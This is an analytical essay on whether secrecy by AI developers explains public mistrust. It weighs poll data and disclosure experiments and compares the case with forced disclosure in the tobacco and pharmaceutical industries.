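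Another approach is to compare trust with what developers disclose. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly was 21% in 2023, 23% in 2024, 31% in 2025 and 27% in 2026. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Trust and the Index scores seem unrelated from year to year. Trust rose 2 points when the average score rose 21, and 8 points when it fell 17.

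The result changes if each Index score is instead paired with trust a year later, on the theory that opinion takes time to respond. The scores of 37, 58 and 41 then go with trust of 23%, 31% and 27%, and the correlation changes from about −0.2 to above 0.9 (a value of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in exact proportion).

Neither result means much. Two unrelated series of three numbers will have the same rank order one time in six by luck, and anyone who chooses the time lag after seeing the data has more than one chance to find a match. The Index also changed its questions and its set of companies between editions. Few members of the public are likely to have heard of it, so a change in disclosure would have to reach them through the news or experts.

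Pew has a longer series, though it asks about AI and not the companies. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% by the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew changed the question's wording after 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), but that was before the jump. The jump followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when millions of people first tried a capable chatbot. The things people saw AI do, or read about it, explain the jump more easily than any increase in developers' secrecy over those few months.

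Morning Consult measures net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. Laughlin reports that average net trust across ten AI brands in the US rose from about 6 in January 2025 to 12 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin points out that the fall came during a run of bad news about deepfakes, layoffs blamed on AI, and chatbots' effects on mental health and privacy. No one has tested whether those stories caused the fall.

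### Differences between companies

If opacity causes mistrust, people should put more trust in developers that disclose more. Here the polls fit the opacity explanation better. Laughlin's figures imply that, among Americans with an opinion of each brand in spring 2026, about 72% trusted Google's Gemini, 65% Anthropic, 58% OpenAI, 56% Meta AI, 50% DeepSeek and 45% xAI. The companies rank in a similar order on the Transparency Index, where Anthropic scored highest of the six, with Google second and xAI far behind.

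Other factors could also explain the pattern. Google has had more than two decades to make its products familiar, DeepSeek is Chinese, and many people's view of xAI probably depends on what they think of Elon Musk. Most people also know too little about some of these brands to reward them for openness. In the same survey, the share of people with no opinion was 80% for xAI, 73% for Anthropic and 44% for OpenAI.

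CNBC's poll of young adults doesn't show the pattern either. In that poll, 31% trusted OpenAI's Sam Altman, 30% trusted Musk and 29% trusted Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, although Musk's xAI scored less than half as much on the Index as either OpenAI or Meta.

Reputation can also vary far more than disclosure does. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in the Harris Poll's 2026 reputation ranking of the 100 most visible brands in America. Anthropic disclosed somewhat more than OpenAI, but hardly enough to explain that gap. Axios links the better reputations to smaller differences between the parties. Republicans and Democrats differed by 1 point on Anthropic and by 12 points on OpenAI, up from 1 point in 2024. Members of both parties could read the same system cards, so disclosure cannot explain why their opinions of OpenAI diverged.

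Anthropic had also angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards on its technology. A public stand like this may affect people's view of a company's integrity more than a technical document that few of them read, but the ranking cannot show whether this one did.

### Differences between countries

OpenAI withholds the same facts about its models from Nigerians as from Canadians, but Nigerians trust ChatGPT far more, so secrecy alone doesn't explain mistrust. Morning Consult tracks ChatGPT in 28 countries, more countries than for any other AI brand. It found net trust of 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India and 56 in Brazil, but 22 in Germany, 18 in the US, 11 in the UK and 3 in Canada. In the year to April 2026, ChatGPT's net trust rose by 10 points in India and fell by more than 6 in Australia.

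People in countries with more trust in AI also seem to want openness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics on AI, cites a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. In total, 79% said that companies should have to disclose their use of AI, and the view was common in every country. If people want disclosure almost everywhere, their wish for it cannot explain why they trust AI so much more in some countries than in others.

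Trust in government varies much more. In the Ipsos survey, 81% of people in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and 65% in India trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 40% in Canada, 39% in Great Britain and 31% in the US, the lowest of all. Across the 22 countries in both this survey and Morning Consult's, trust in government and net trust in ChatGPT correlate at about 0.7. Net trust in ChatGPT averages 49 in the seven countries where more than 60% of people trust their government on AI, and 17 in the eight where 46% or fewer do.

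People may accept a company they cannot examine because they believe the state is keeping it under control. Or they may trust large institutions in general, whether companies or governments. People in some countries may also give pollsters favourable answers more readily, which would raise both figures. Stanford HAI warns that another online survey's Nigerian sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, and other surveys in emerging economies may have the same bias.

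Defenders of the opacity explanation can reasonably reply that people in different countries interpret the same secrecy differently. If so, secrecy does not produce mistrust by itself, and something else must first make people suspicious.

### Does knowing more about AI go with more trust?

The evidence is mixed on whether understanding AI leads people to trust it, as technology companies sometimes hope it will. Quinnipiac University asked people how much they felt they knew about AI. Of those who said "a great deal", 50% were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said "hardly anything". But 25% of the first group trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 12% of the second. Only 14% of respondents claimed to know a great deal, so the figures for them are rough.

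In a 2024 Gallup poll, people who said they knew more about AI were generally less worried about its effects, but they trusted businesses only slightly more. Nearly 70% of those who considered themselves extremely knowledgeable had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, compared with 77% of all adults.

The trend over time does not settle the question either. The share of Americans who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Trust in businesses rose from 23% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026. Young adults provide the best support for the view that knowing more about AI makes people more suspicious. In Quinnipiac's poll, 64% of Gen Z said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, more than any older generation. In Gallup's poll, the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses'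 use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in one year.

Respondents in all these polls rated their own knowledge, and people can misjudge how much they know. Experts do not all trust AI executives either. In Axios' *Expert survey* (2023), 56% of computer science professors at leading US research universities called AI executives "extremely" or "somewhat" disingenuous in their calls for regulation. Experts can still be hopeful about the technology. In a 2024 Pew survey that Stanford HAI cites, 73% of people who had published or presented work at AI conferences expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public.

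In the polls, people who understand AI don't trust AI companies much more than other people do. This suggests that confusion about the technology is not the main cause of mistrust, and that explaining AI better would do little to increase trust in the companies. But the polls don't rule out deliberate secrecy as a cause, because secrecy shuts out experts too. A professor can explain how a language model works in general but cannot know which safety tests a company ran and did not publish. Experts may even notice missing information that other people would not think to ask for.

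Trust in AI companies differs more by income than by knowledge. In a May 2026 poll on whether AI companies can be trusted to use AI responsibly, net trust was +11 among people earning at least $100,000 a year and −22 among those earning under $50,000. The companies are equally opaque to both groups, but richer people may have more reason to expect that AI will benefit them.

### Rival explanations

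Fear of job losses is the most obvious alternative explanation. In Gallup's 2024 poll, 88% of people who thought AI did more harm than good expected it to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 59% of those who thought it did more good than harm. The first group was also more likely to have no trust at all in businesses' use of AI (55% compared with 16%). Young adults fit this explanation well. In the year their trust fell by 10 points, the share who expected job losses rose from 62% to 75%, the largest increase of any age group.

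Fear of job losses tracks mistrust less closely in the population as a whole. In 2023, Gallup found that about 75% of Americans expected AI to reduce jobs and 21% trusted businesses to use it responsibly. By 2026, both figures had risen, to 79% and 27%. Four yearly polls are too few to establish that fear of job losses drives mistrust, and the three on secrecy are too few to establish that secrecy does.

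Quinnipiac found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs overall, but only 30% of those in work worried that it would make their own job obsolete. Many people seem to object more to what they think the companies are doing to others than to any threat to themselves.

A second explanation, which overlaps with the first, is that people dislike the companies' motives and power. When CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 US adults in May 2026 why AI companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities said the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities said they wanted to advance science and medicine and to make tasks simpler. Objections to the companies' motives and power are value challenges, and publishing more about a model does little to answer them.

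Past conduct also affects trust, since several AI developers were already known for something else. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) traces Facebook's poor standing to the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users without their consent. In the 2024 Harris ranking, OpenAI had a reputation score of 71.8, compared with 59.6 for Meta and 58.8 for X, formerly Twitter. Meta was more open than OpenAI in an important respect, because it published the weights of its leading models, yet its reputation was much worse. Past conduct is a weaker explanation for mistrust of OpenAI and Anthropic, since neither was known for social media first.

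Mistrust of AI companies may also be part of a general mistrust of institutions. When Laughlin's respondents rated who can be trusted to use AI responsibly, they gave positive scores only to themselves, their family and their friends. AI companies scored −14, higher than large technology companies (−18), news organisations (−22) and the federal government (−28). Similarly, Pew's February survey found that more people lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI (67%) than in companies to develop it responsibly (59%). In Britain, YouGov found that no business sector had a positive net score for its use of AI.

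General mistrust of companies cannot fully explain mistrust of AI companies, however. Morning Consult sorts the brands it tracks in the US into 198 categories, and AI had the tenth highest level of distrust, just above social media, while tobacco had the highest. If Americans distrusted every company equally, AI would be somewhere in the middle, so people must have a more specific complaint against it.

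The best defense of the opacity explanation is that secrecy makes each of these complaints worse. Workers cannot check what a company says about jobs if it publishes no detailed figures on how businesses use its models. A company's power is more worrying when outsiders cannot see how the company uses it. Cambridge Analytica became a scandal partly because the public learned of it years after the data had changed hands, and people who remember it have reason to wonder what AI companies have yet to reveal. People who distrust institutions in general will rely on that distrust when they lack evidence about a particular company.

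The polls cannot rule out opacity as a reason people mistrust AI companies. Morning Consult asked the same people about jobs, candour and trust, so its data could be used to check whether, among people with similar fears about jobs, views on candour are linked to trust. But Laughlin reports the answers to each question separately.

If the reply is right, secrecy increases mistrust that has other causes, and openness would help only when the facts are reassuring. A developer that disclosed its plans for automating office work might calm people who had imagined something worse, but disclosure would confirm people's fears if the plans were to replace most of the staff.

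## Does disclosure make people trust a company more?

In most experiments on AI companies, people think better of a company when they read that it explains its technology or that outsiders have checked it. Most of these companies are invented, though, and participants know only what the researchers tell them. In studies of governments, openness raises trust only slightly on average, and in some experiments it reduces trust.

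### Invented companies that explain themselves

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked 600 people in Singapore to rate short descriptions of AI companies. Each description had five lines, one per trait, and each line had a bad, a middling and a good version, which made 243 possible descriptions. Each participant rated 40 descriptions, and the researchers set aside the first 13 as practice. Because the traits varied independently, the remaining 16,200 ratings show how much each line added to a company's score.

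| Trait | Bad version | Middling version and its gain | Good version and its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Gives no explanations of how its AI works | Gives selective explanations: +0.87 | Gives full explanations: +1.82 |
| Benevolence | Does not envision its technology's benefits for society; ignores customer feedback | Envisions the benefits; ignores feedback: +0.69 | Envisions the benefits; uses feedback: +1.52 |
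| Standards | Follows internal standards | Follows national industry standards: +0.47 | Follows international industry standards: +0.62 |
| Training data | Limited amount from public sources | Large amount from public sources: +0.43 | Limited amount designed for the task: +0.02 |
| Reliability | Works in standard environments | Also works in some complex ones: +0.12 | Also works in a variety of complex ones: +0.14 |

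Full explanations raised ratings the most, followed by benevolence. A company with the bad version of every trait scored about 2.9, and full explanations alone raised that to about 4.7. Selective explanations raised it roughly half as much. Prissé and colleagues do not give the range of the rating scale, so these gains are more informative relative to each other than on their own. Participants also chose between pairs of companies that each had one good trait and were middling in the rest. The company with full explanations beat the benevolent one in 57.5% of choices and the highly reliable one in about 80%.

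Prissé and colleagues took their traits from an earlier framework, which defines transparency as how well a company understands the way its technology makes decisions. But their descriptions of transparency varied only how much the company explains. A company can fully explain only what it understands, so participants may have rewarded companies for understanding their technology as much as for being open about it. No frontier developer could honestly claim to give full explanations, because none can say exactly why its models give the answers they do. The line about transparency also didn't mention safety tests or incidents, which would reveal more about how careful a developer is.

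Participants read that the company had given an explanation, but never saw the explanation itself. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people value explanations they may not understand because they expect others to evaluate the technology for them. That would fit Singapore, where most people trust their government to regulate AI. But participants had only five lines to go on, and may have responded favorably to the ones that sounded good. The researchers recruited participants through Telegram groups, and many were probably students.

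Transparency and benevolence reinforced each other. A company that was both transparent and benevolent gained about 0.4 more than the two separate gains combined. Explanations may therefore do less for a company whose motives people doubt, and polls suggest that many Americans doubt the motives of AI companies.

Xu and Dong (2026), in *The responsibility to inform*, gave people something closer to a real disclosure. They wrote two versions of a blog post by an invented company, BrightPathAI, and showed one or the other to 270 people in the United States and 275 in China. The candid version described the company's training data and admitted its models' limitations. It also linked to user forums and public consultations, and described an independent ethics board and ways to appeal. The vague version praised the product and promised responsible innovation without giving details.

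Participants then rated how ready they were to engage with the company's product, including whether they were open to learning more about it. This readiness is not the same as trust in the company. The effects Xu and Dong report add up to a gain in readiness of about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale in the US and 1.4 in China. The Chinese participants were a convenience sample, and 93% had degrees, so the difference between the countries may mean little.

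Only the version of BrightPathAI in the candid post had an ethics board and an appeals process, so readers who preferred it may have been responding to a better-run company rather than a more open one. No group got the same facts from another source, so the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

Americans gave the vague post a surprisingly high transparency rating of 4.5 out of 7, above the middle of the scale, compared with 5.9 for the candid post. Many of them apparently did not mind, or did not notice, that the vague post contained hardly any facts. The players in Jin and colleagues' laboratory game were similarly slow to become suspicious of silence.

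Xu and Dong also examined why the candid post worked. More than half of the effect they could trace came from readers' belief that the company gave substantial information, and some came from their belief that the company was accountable. Whether readers thought the company invited participation made no significant difference.

This part of the evidence is weaker, because the same people rated the company's openness and their own readiness in one questionnaire. Anyone with a good general impression of BrightPathAI would tend to rate both highly, which inflates the link between them. If general liking accounts for 30% of the variation in each of two answers that have nothing else in common, the answers will still have a correlation of 0.3. In China, a model based mainly on the openness ratings accounted for 83% of the variation in readiness, which suggests that the two sets of questions were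 partly measuring the same impression. The comparison between the two posts does not have this problem, because readers were assigned to them at random.

Disclosure may matter most to people who already dislike AI. Park and Young Yoon (2025), in *AI algorithm transparency, pipelines for trust not prisms*, varied how transparent a company was about its algorithm and how much the issue mattered to participants. People who disliked AI in general tended to trust the parent company less, but this effect was weaker when transparency was high, particularly when the issue mattered to them. *Beyond the code* (2024) reports another online experiment, with 537 people, in which signs of transparency made users more satisfied with their relationship with an AI company by increasing their trust in both the AI system and the company.

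### Checks by outsiders

Because any company can claim to be open, the public may care who confirms the claim. In a 2026 survey experiment with 3,002 people, researchers randomly varied features of firms, including whether anyone had audited their AI. Participants favored firms that carried out audits, but they valued external audits more than a company's audit of itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for third-party audits of AI developers, cites research from several industries in which audits made companies' claims more credible than self-reporting alone.

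A certification label shows people that someone has checked a product. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) tested labels for "trustworthy AI" in three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an invented AI system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview. Some saw a label and an explanation of what it meant. The researchers measured trust in the system's competence, which they call cognitive trust, and willingness to use it, both on seven-point scales.

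| Experiment | Participants | Label | Gain in cognitive trust | Gain in willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, mostly in Germany | Simple | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 232, mostly in Germany | Simple | 2.06 | 2.21 |
| 2 | The same 232 | Detailed, listing seven requirements | 2.63 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 846, nearly all in the UK | Detailed | 0.77 | 0.55 |

Labels raised trust in every experiment, but by very different amounts. The simple label had twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, although the system was the same and the researchers recruited both groups through social media and direct messages. In the third experiment, which used a sample designed to represent the UK population, the detailed label had less than a third of its earlier effect on trust. The smaller figures are probably the better guide to public opinion. The third experiment also included systems that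 recommend music or television series, and the label worked about as well for them as for systems that judge job and university applications.

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) reports a similar result from an earlier survey of 302 people. Certification labels increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, whether the stakes were high or low.

The third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues also tested what labels do to competitors. Every participant rated two systems. Those who saw a label on one system trusted the competence of the unlabelled one less than participants who saw no labels did. This resembles unravelling, in which disclosure by some companies makes the silence of others look bad. But the researchers had explicitly told everyone that the unlabelled system had no certificate, which fewer people might have noticed on their own. The result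 also means that an experiment on a single company can exaggerate what openness would do for a whole industry, because part of the trust one company gains may be trust that its rivals lose.

MyJob does not exist, so no expert had assessed it, but the label still raised trust. It would presumably do the same for a real system that did not deserve a certificate. Labels can help people place their trust well only if the body that awards them is honest and competent, and none of these participants could judge that.

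How an audit is conducted may affect people's trust more than what it finds. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, ran survey experiments on election audits with 2,000 Americans. The way officials conducted an audit, including who did it, affected confidence much more than its findings did, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. If people respond to AI audits in the same way, a developer could publish an unflattering audit without losing much trust, provided the auditor was independent. However, election audits check whether officials counted the votes correctly, a question voters already understand. A report on a model's dangerous abilities may worry readers who had never considered the danger.

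### Openness in government

Researchers have studied openness in governments far more than in AI companies. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (Wang and Guan, 2023) combined 436 estimates from 49 studies of whether transparency raises citizens' trust in government. The average effect was positive but small (0.13).

An effect of 0.13 is small on either of the scales researchers commonly use to combine such studies. If it is a correlation, transparency accounts for less than 2% of the variation in trust between people (0.13² ≈ 0.017). If it is a difference between two groups in standard deviations, a random person from the higher-transparency group would trust the government more than a random person from the other group about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. If some of the estimates come from surveys that measured perceived transparency and trust in the same questionnaire, the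 real effect is probably even smaller.

Wang and Guan found that transparency had a weaker effect on trust when governments released information through computers, and when they opened up their decision-making. Both findings are discouraging for AI developers, which publish system cards online and whose critics often want to know how they decide that a model is safe to release. The effect also did not grow steadily as transparency increased.

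In *Transparency and trust*, a set of three experiments on a government organisation, transparency did not raise trust, and it could lower trust if people were disappointed with how transparent the government was. The paper calls transparency a "hygiene factor", a term from research on job satisfaction for something that people resent lacking but soon take for granted once they have it.

If openness works the same way for AI companies, secrecy could cause mistrust even though disclosure would not create much trust. A developer that disclosed more would remove one grievance, but people would still need some other reason to trust it. Companies that advertise their openness also risk disappointing people. Readers who expect a full account from a system card and find that it omits the training data may think worse of the developer than if it had promised nothing.

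Few people read government records or system cards, but knowing that the documents exist might reassure them. *Latent transparency and trust in government* tested this in two survey experiments with American adults. Researchers told some of them about the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to request federal records, or about the data that the government publishes. To the researchers' surprise, this information tended to have no effect on trust in government agencies or to lower it slightly. One possible reason is that telling people they can request records also reminds them that officials have things to hide.

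The effect of disclosure also depends on people's existing attitudes. In an online experiment on government, *Transparency and Trust in Government*, a high level of transparency made the government seem more benevolent to people who knew little about the subject and were not inclined to trust the government. It made no difference to people who knew equally little but were inclined to trust it. Park and Young Yoon found the same pattern for AI companies, which suggests that disclosure may win over sceptics. But a low level of transparency made both groups think the government less competent, so limited disclosure may do harm. In Singapore, people viewed AI companies somewhat more favourably when the companies gave selective explanations. However, participants read only that the company gave explanations, not the explanations themselves, so the contents could not disappoint them.

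*Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders?* combined 461 estimates from 75 studies of how people respond to information about public bodies' performance. The information tended to improve attitudes, and it did so more when the news was good and when it came from a third party.

### Disclosures that lower trust

Some disclosures reliably reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in people and organisations that disclose using AI in their work, including professors, supervisors, analysts, artists and investment funds. Participants consistently trusted them less than those who did not disclose AI use. The loss of trust was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear.

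These experiments studied users of AI, not the companies that make it. A professor who admits to marking essays with AI reveals that a machine did work students expected a person to do. A developer that publishes its safety tests makes no such admission, and everyone already knows it builds AI. We therefore cannot assume that disclosure would reduce trust in AI companies by the same amount.

Schilke and Reimann found evidence that disclosure lowers trust because it makes people see the conduct as less legitimate. A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traces this to norms that people usually take for granted. When participants learned that someone had used AI, they saw the work as less typical, then the person as less committed and the result as less authentic, and they trusted the person less. This is evidence that secrecy can protect what Suchman called cognitive legitimacy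 by keeping people from questioning a practice. An AI company could face the same penalty if it disclosed something routine in the industry that the public had never thought about, such as how often models misbehave in tests.

Disclosing AI use reduced trust even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The researchers are unsure whether people will become less suspicious as AI becomes more common.

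Trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's use of AI than when the person disclosed it. Whether silence is the better choice therefore depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose that disclosure lowers trust by 4 points and exposure lowers it by 10. If the chance of exposure is 20%, silence loses 2 points on average and is better for anyone who cares only about trust. Above 40%, disclosure is better. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company with an embarrassing test result, although nobody has measured these two losses of trust for a developer. Journalists, auditors and employees who are free to speak all raise the chance of exposure, which makes silence riskier.

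The amount of detail can matter too. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, readers saw news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed version lowered their trust and made them less likely to subscribe. Yet about two thirds of participants said they preferred detailed disclosures. People can want a disclosure and still trust the discloser less after reading it, which is another reason not to predict trust from poll support for transparency.

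Lower trust is not always bad. Readers of the detailed disclosures also checked the articles' sources more often, and a reader who trusts an article less but checks it more may be better informed than one who trusts it. Similarly, a customer who stops asking a chatbot for medical advice after its developer publishes a high error rate may be better informed than one who keeps trusting it.

### Why the results differ

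Much of the disagreement comes from what the disclosures revealed. The descriptions in Singapore contained nothing that could disappoint anyone, and BrightPathAI's candid post combined some limitations with news of an ethics board. Schilke and Reimann's participants learned something that many of them disliked. Suppose that candour itself adds 1 point of trust, a good test result adds 2 and a bad result subtracts 3. A company that publishes a good result gains 3 points, and one that publishes a bad result loses 2. Researchers who tested only good results would conclude that candour adds 3 points, when it adds only 1.

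In experiments with invented companies, participants also have no reason to doubt that a company provides full explanations, because the researchers tell them it does. Someone who reads the same claim on a real company's website has to decide whether to believe it. The experiments on audits and labels come closer to this problem, and participants did give more credit when someone outside the company had done the checking. But they still took the researchers' word that an audit had happened.

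People also judge real companies by their past. Those who read about BrightPathAI had nothing else to judge it by, so one blog post could have a large effect. Most Americans already had an opinion of OpenAI in spring 2026, and they would weigh a new system card against everything they had heard about the company, its products and its chief executive. Citizens also have long experience of their governments, which may be why the average effect of disclosure in government is so small. Real AI companies could be more like governments than like BrightPathAI in this respect.

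Participants in experiments also pay more attention to disclosures than the public does. They read what the researchers give them, often knowing that questions will follow. Hardly anyone outside the field reads a system card. Most people hear about a disclosure only if a journalist, a friend or an opponent of the company tells them about it, and that account may differ from what the company published.

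The findings on prior attitudes are the hardest to reconcile. Park and Young Yoon's experiment and the one on government suggest that openness helps most with people who start out suspicious, whereas in Singapore it helped companies more if they already seemed benevolent. Xu and Dong found some of each pattern among Americans. The candid post improved perceptions of the company's openness more among people who did not hold businesses responsible for governing AI, perhaps because they expected less of the company. But among those who did, seeing the company as informative was more strongly linked to willingness to use its product. Xu and Dong found neither effect in China.

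These findings may be compatible if people are suspicious for different reasons. Information can reassure someone who is wary of AI because it is unfamiliar, but someone who believes a company puts profit before safety may see the same information as public relations. AI companies face both groups, but none of the experiments separated them.

### The experiment nobody has run

No researcher appears to have randomly varied what a real frontier developer discloses and measured whether people trusted it more. A large developer could do this when it releases a new model by randomly assigning users to see different notices in its app. One group would get the usual announcement, and a second would also get a short, readable summary of the model's safety tests. A third would get the same summary from an independent organisation that had repeated the tests.

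Comparing the developer's summary with the usual announcement would measure the total effect of disclosure. Comparing the developer's summary with the independent organisation's would show whether the source matters when the facts are the same. Before publishing anything, the developer could also test whether secrecy itself causes mistrust by telling another group that it had run the tests but had not released the results.

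The experiment would have to cover several models, so that some of the results were bad. It should also measure behavior as well as questionnaire answers. Researchers could record whether people take real risks, such as uploading private documents, acting on the model's advice without checking it, or letting it spend their money. They would need to repeat the measurements months later, because the effect of one notice may fade in days.

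It would also need many more people than the experiments on invented companies had. Researchers need about 930 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. Xu and Dong had roughly 135 per group in each country, so they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.34 standard deviations or more. An app with millions of users could easily supply enough participants.

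However, users are a biased sample, because the people who most mistrust a company may refuse to use its products. Researchers would also have to send the same notices to a separate panel of non-users. Worrying results would reach the news, where users who had received only the usual announcement would hear about them. The developer could limit this problem by measuring reactions quickly, but it would then learn less about lasting trust.

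The main obstacle is that the developer would have to commit in advance to publishing its safety test results, whatever they were. Developers that expected bad results would have the least reason to agree, so those that volunteered would probably have the least to hide.

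## What happened when industries that hid evidence of harm were forced to disclose it?

Courts and governments have forced tobacco companies to hand over internal papers, drug companies to register their trials, and American factories to report the toxic chemicals they released. Conduct improved in all three industries, although researchers disagree about how much of the improvement came from disclosure. There is little sign that the public came to trust any of these industries more.

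### Tobacco

Tobacco companies hid that their own research had confirmed the harm of smoking, although the danger itself was not a secret. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) traces the case against cigarettes to studies from the 1950s, including one by the American Cancer Society that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. From 1954, manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product", one executive explained. At the same time, the companies privately funded research that supported the link between smoking and disease.

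The campaign helped keep regulation weak. The first compulsory warning on American cigarette packs, in 1966, was a single line stating that smoking may be hazardous to health. The companies had lobbied against anything stronger, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on each pack.

Leaks and lawsuits eventually exposed the tobacco companies' research. In 1994 a paralegal, Merrell Williams, leaked thousands of pages belonging to the manufacturer Brown & Williamson. Minnesota sued the industry the same year and obtained about 35 million pages. In 1998 the four largest companies signed a settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general, expected to cost them $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. They also had to put their litigation documents online and stop advertising with cartoon characters and on most billboards. In 2006 a federal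 judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law by conspiring for decades to deceive the public about smoking. She ordered them to publish corrections, but appeals delayed the first of these until 2017.

The documents' effect on smoking is hard to isolate. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 24% in 1998 and 12% in 2022. The rate fell by roughly half a percentage point a year both before and after the settlement, although as a proportion of the remaining smokers, the annual decline rose from just under 2% to about 3%. But cigarettes also became much more expensive, partly because the companies raised prices to pay for the settlement, and many states banned smoking in bars and restaurants. The documents probably helped most by strengthening the lawsuits that led to the payments and advertising limits.

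Disclosure did not restore trust in the tobacco companies. Nearly three decades after the settlement, Americans distrusted tobacco brands more than any others that Morning Consult tracks. This mistrust is well placed. People learned little new about cigarettes from the documents, but they learned a lot about the companies' integrity. No tobacco company published its research in 1954, so nobody can say how the public would have treated one that did.

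### Medicines

Drug companies hid less from the authorities. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including the failures. But doctors relied on medical journals, where many of the failed trials never appeared.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared what journals published about 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total, against the FDA's files on the same trials.

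| FDA's judgement | Trials | Appeared positive in journals | Appeared negative or questionable in journals | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 published antidepressant trials would have thought that 94% were positive, but only 51% of all the trials in the FDA's files were. The drugs also seemed 32% more effective in the journals than in the complete data. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had rejected them, so the gap does not prove deliberate secrecy.

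The FDA's access to the full results protected its decisions about which drugs to approve, but did little for doctors deciding whether to prescribe them. Confidential disclosure can therefore make a company accountable to a regulator while leaving everyone else misinformed.

Some of the missing results concerned harm. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for concealing trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children, including evidence of a raised risk of suicidal behaviour. The company settled and agreed to publish its trial results. The same year, an international committee of journal editors announced that its members would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance. Registrations rose 73% within five months of the policy taking effect in 2005. In 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post results.

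Registration means recording in a public database, before a trial begins, what the trial will measure. Outsiders can then notice if a trial disappears or its main outcome changes. Changing the main outcome can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose such a drug has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing to work on any one measure. If researchers record 14 independent measures, the chance that at least one looks good is about 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Without registration, they can present that measure as the trial's purpose.

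*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a different cardiovascular measure, so about half of them might have looked successful if researchers could have chosen the main outcome afterwards.

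Kaplan and Irvin do not conclude that registration caused the fall. Routine heart care had also improved, for example, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. Publicly funded researchers ran the trials, and nearly all large trials of this kind are published, so the result is better evidence about researchers choosing which outcomes to report than about companies withholding studies.

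Other comparisons of registered and unregistered trials have had mixed results. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration policy*, 89% of 35 unregistered trials reported favourable results, compared with 64% of 390 registered ones. But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were just as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug. This may be because companies were quicker to register trials they expected to go well.

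Companies became more honest about antidepressants. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 study with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported 7 of the 15 negative trials accurately (47%), up from 11% for the older drugs. Six of the others were never published, and two were published only in a combined analysis that used a different statistical method and gave a positive result. New rules probably explain much of the improvement, but antidepressants had also attracted lawsuits and bad publicity, which might have been enough to cause it on their own.

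### Compliance today

Many companies and researchers still fail to post trial results. In March 2026 the FDA (2026) reminded more than 2,200 of them to do so. It estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the US law had no results in the public database. Turner and colleagues reported that more than $5 billion in potential fines under the law had gone uncollected. According to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, followed by only eight formal notices and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that two more companies received letters in October 2026.

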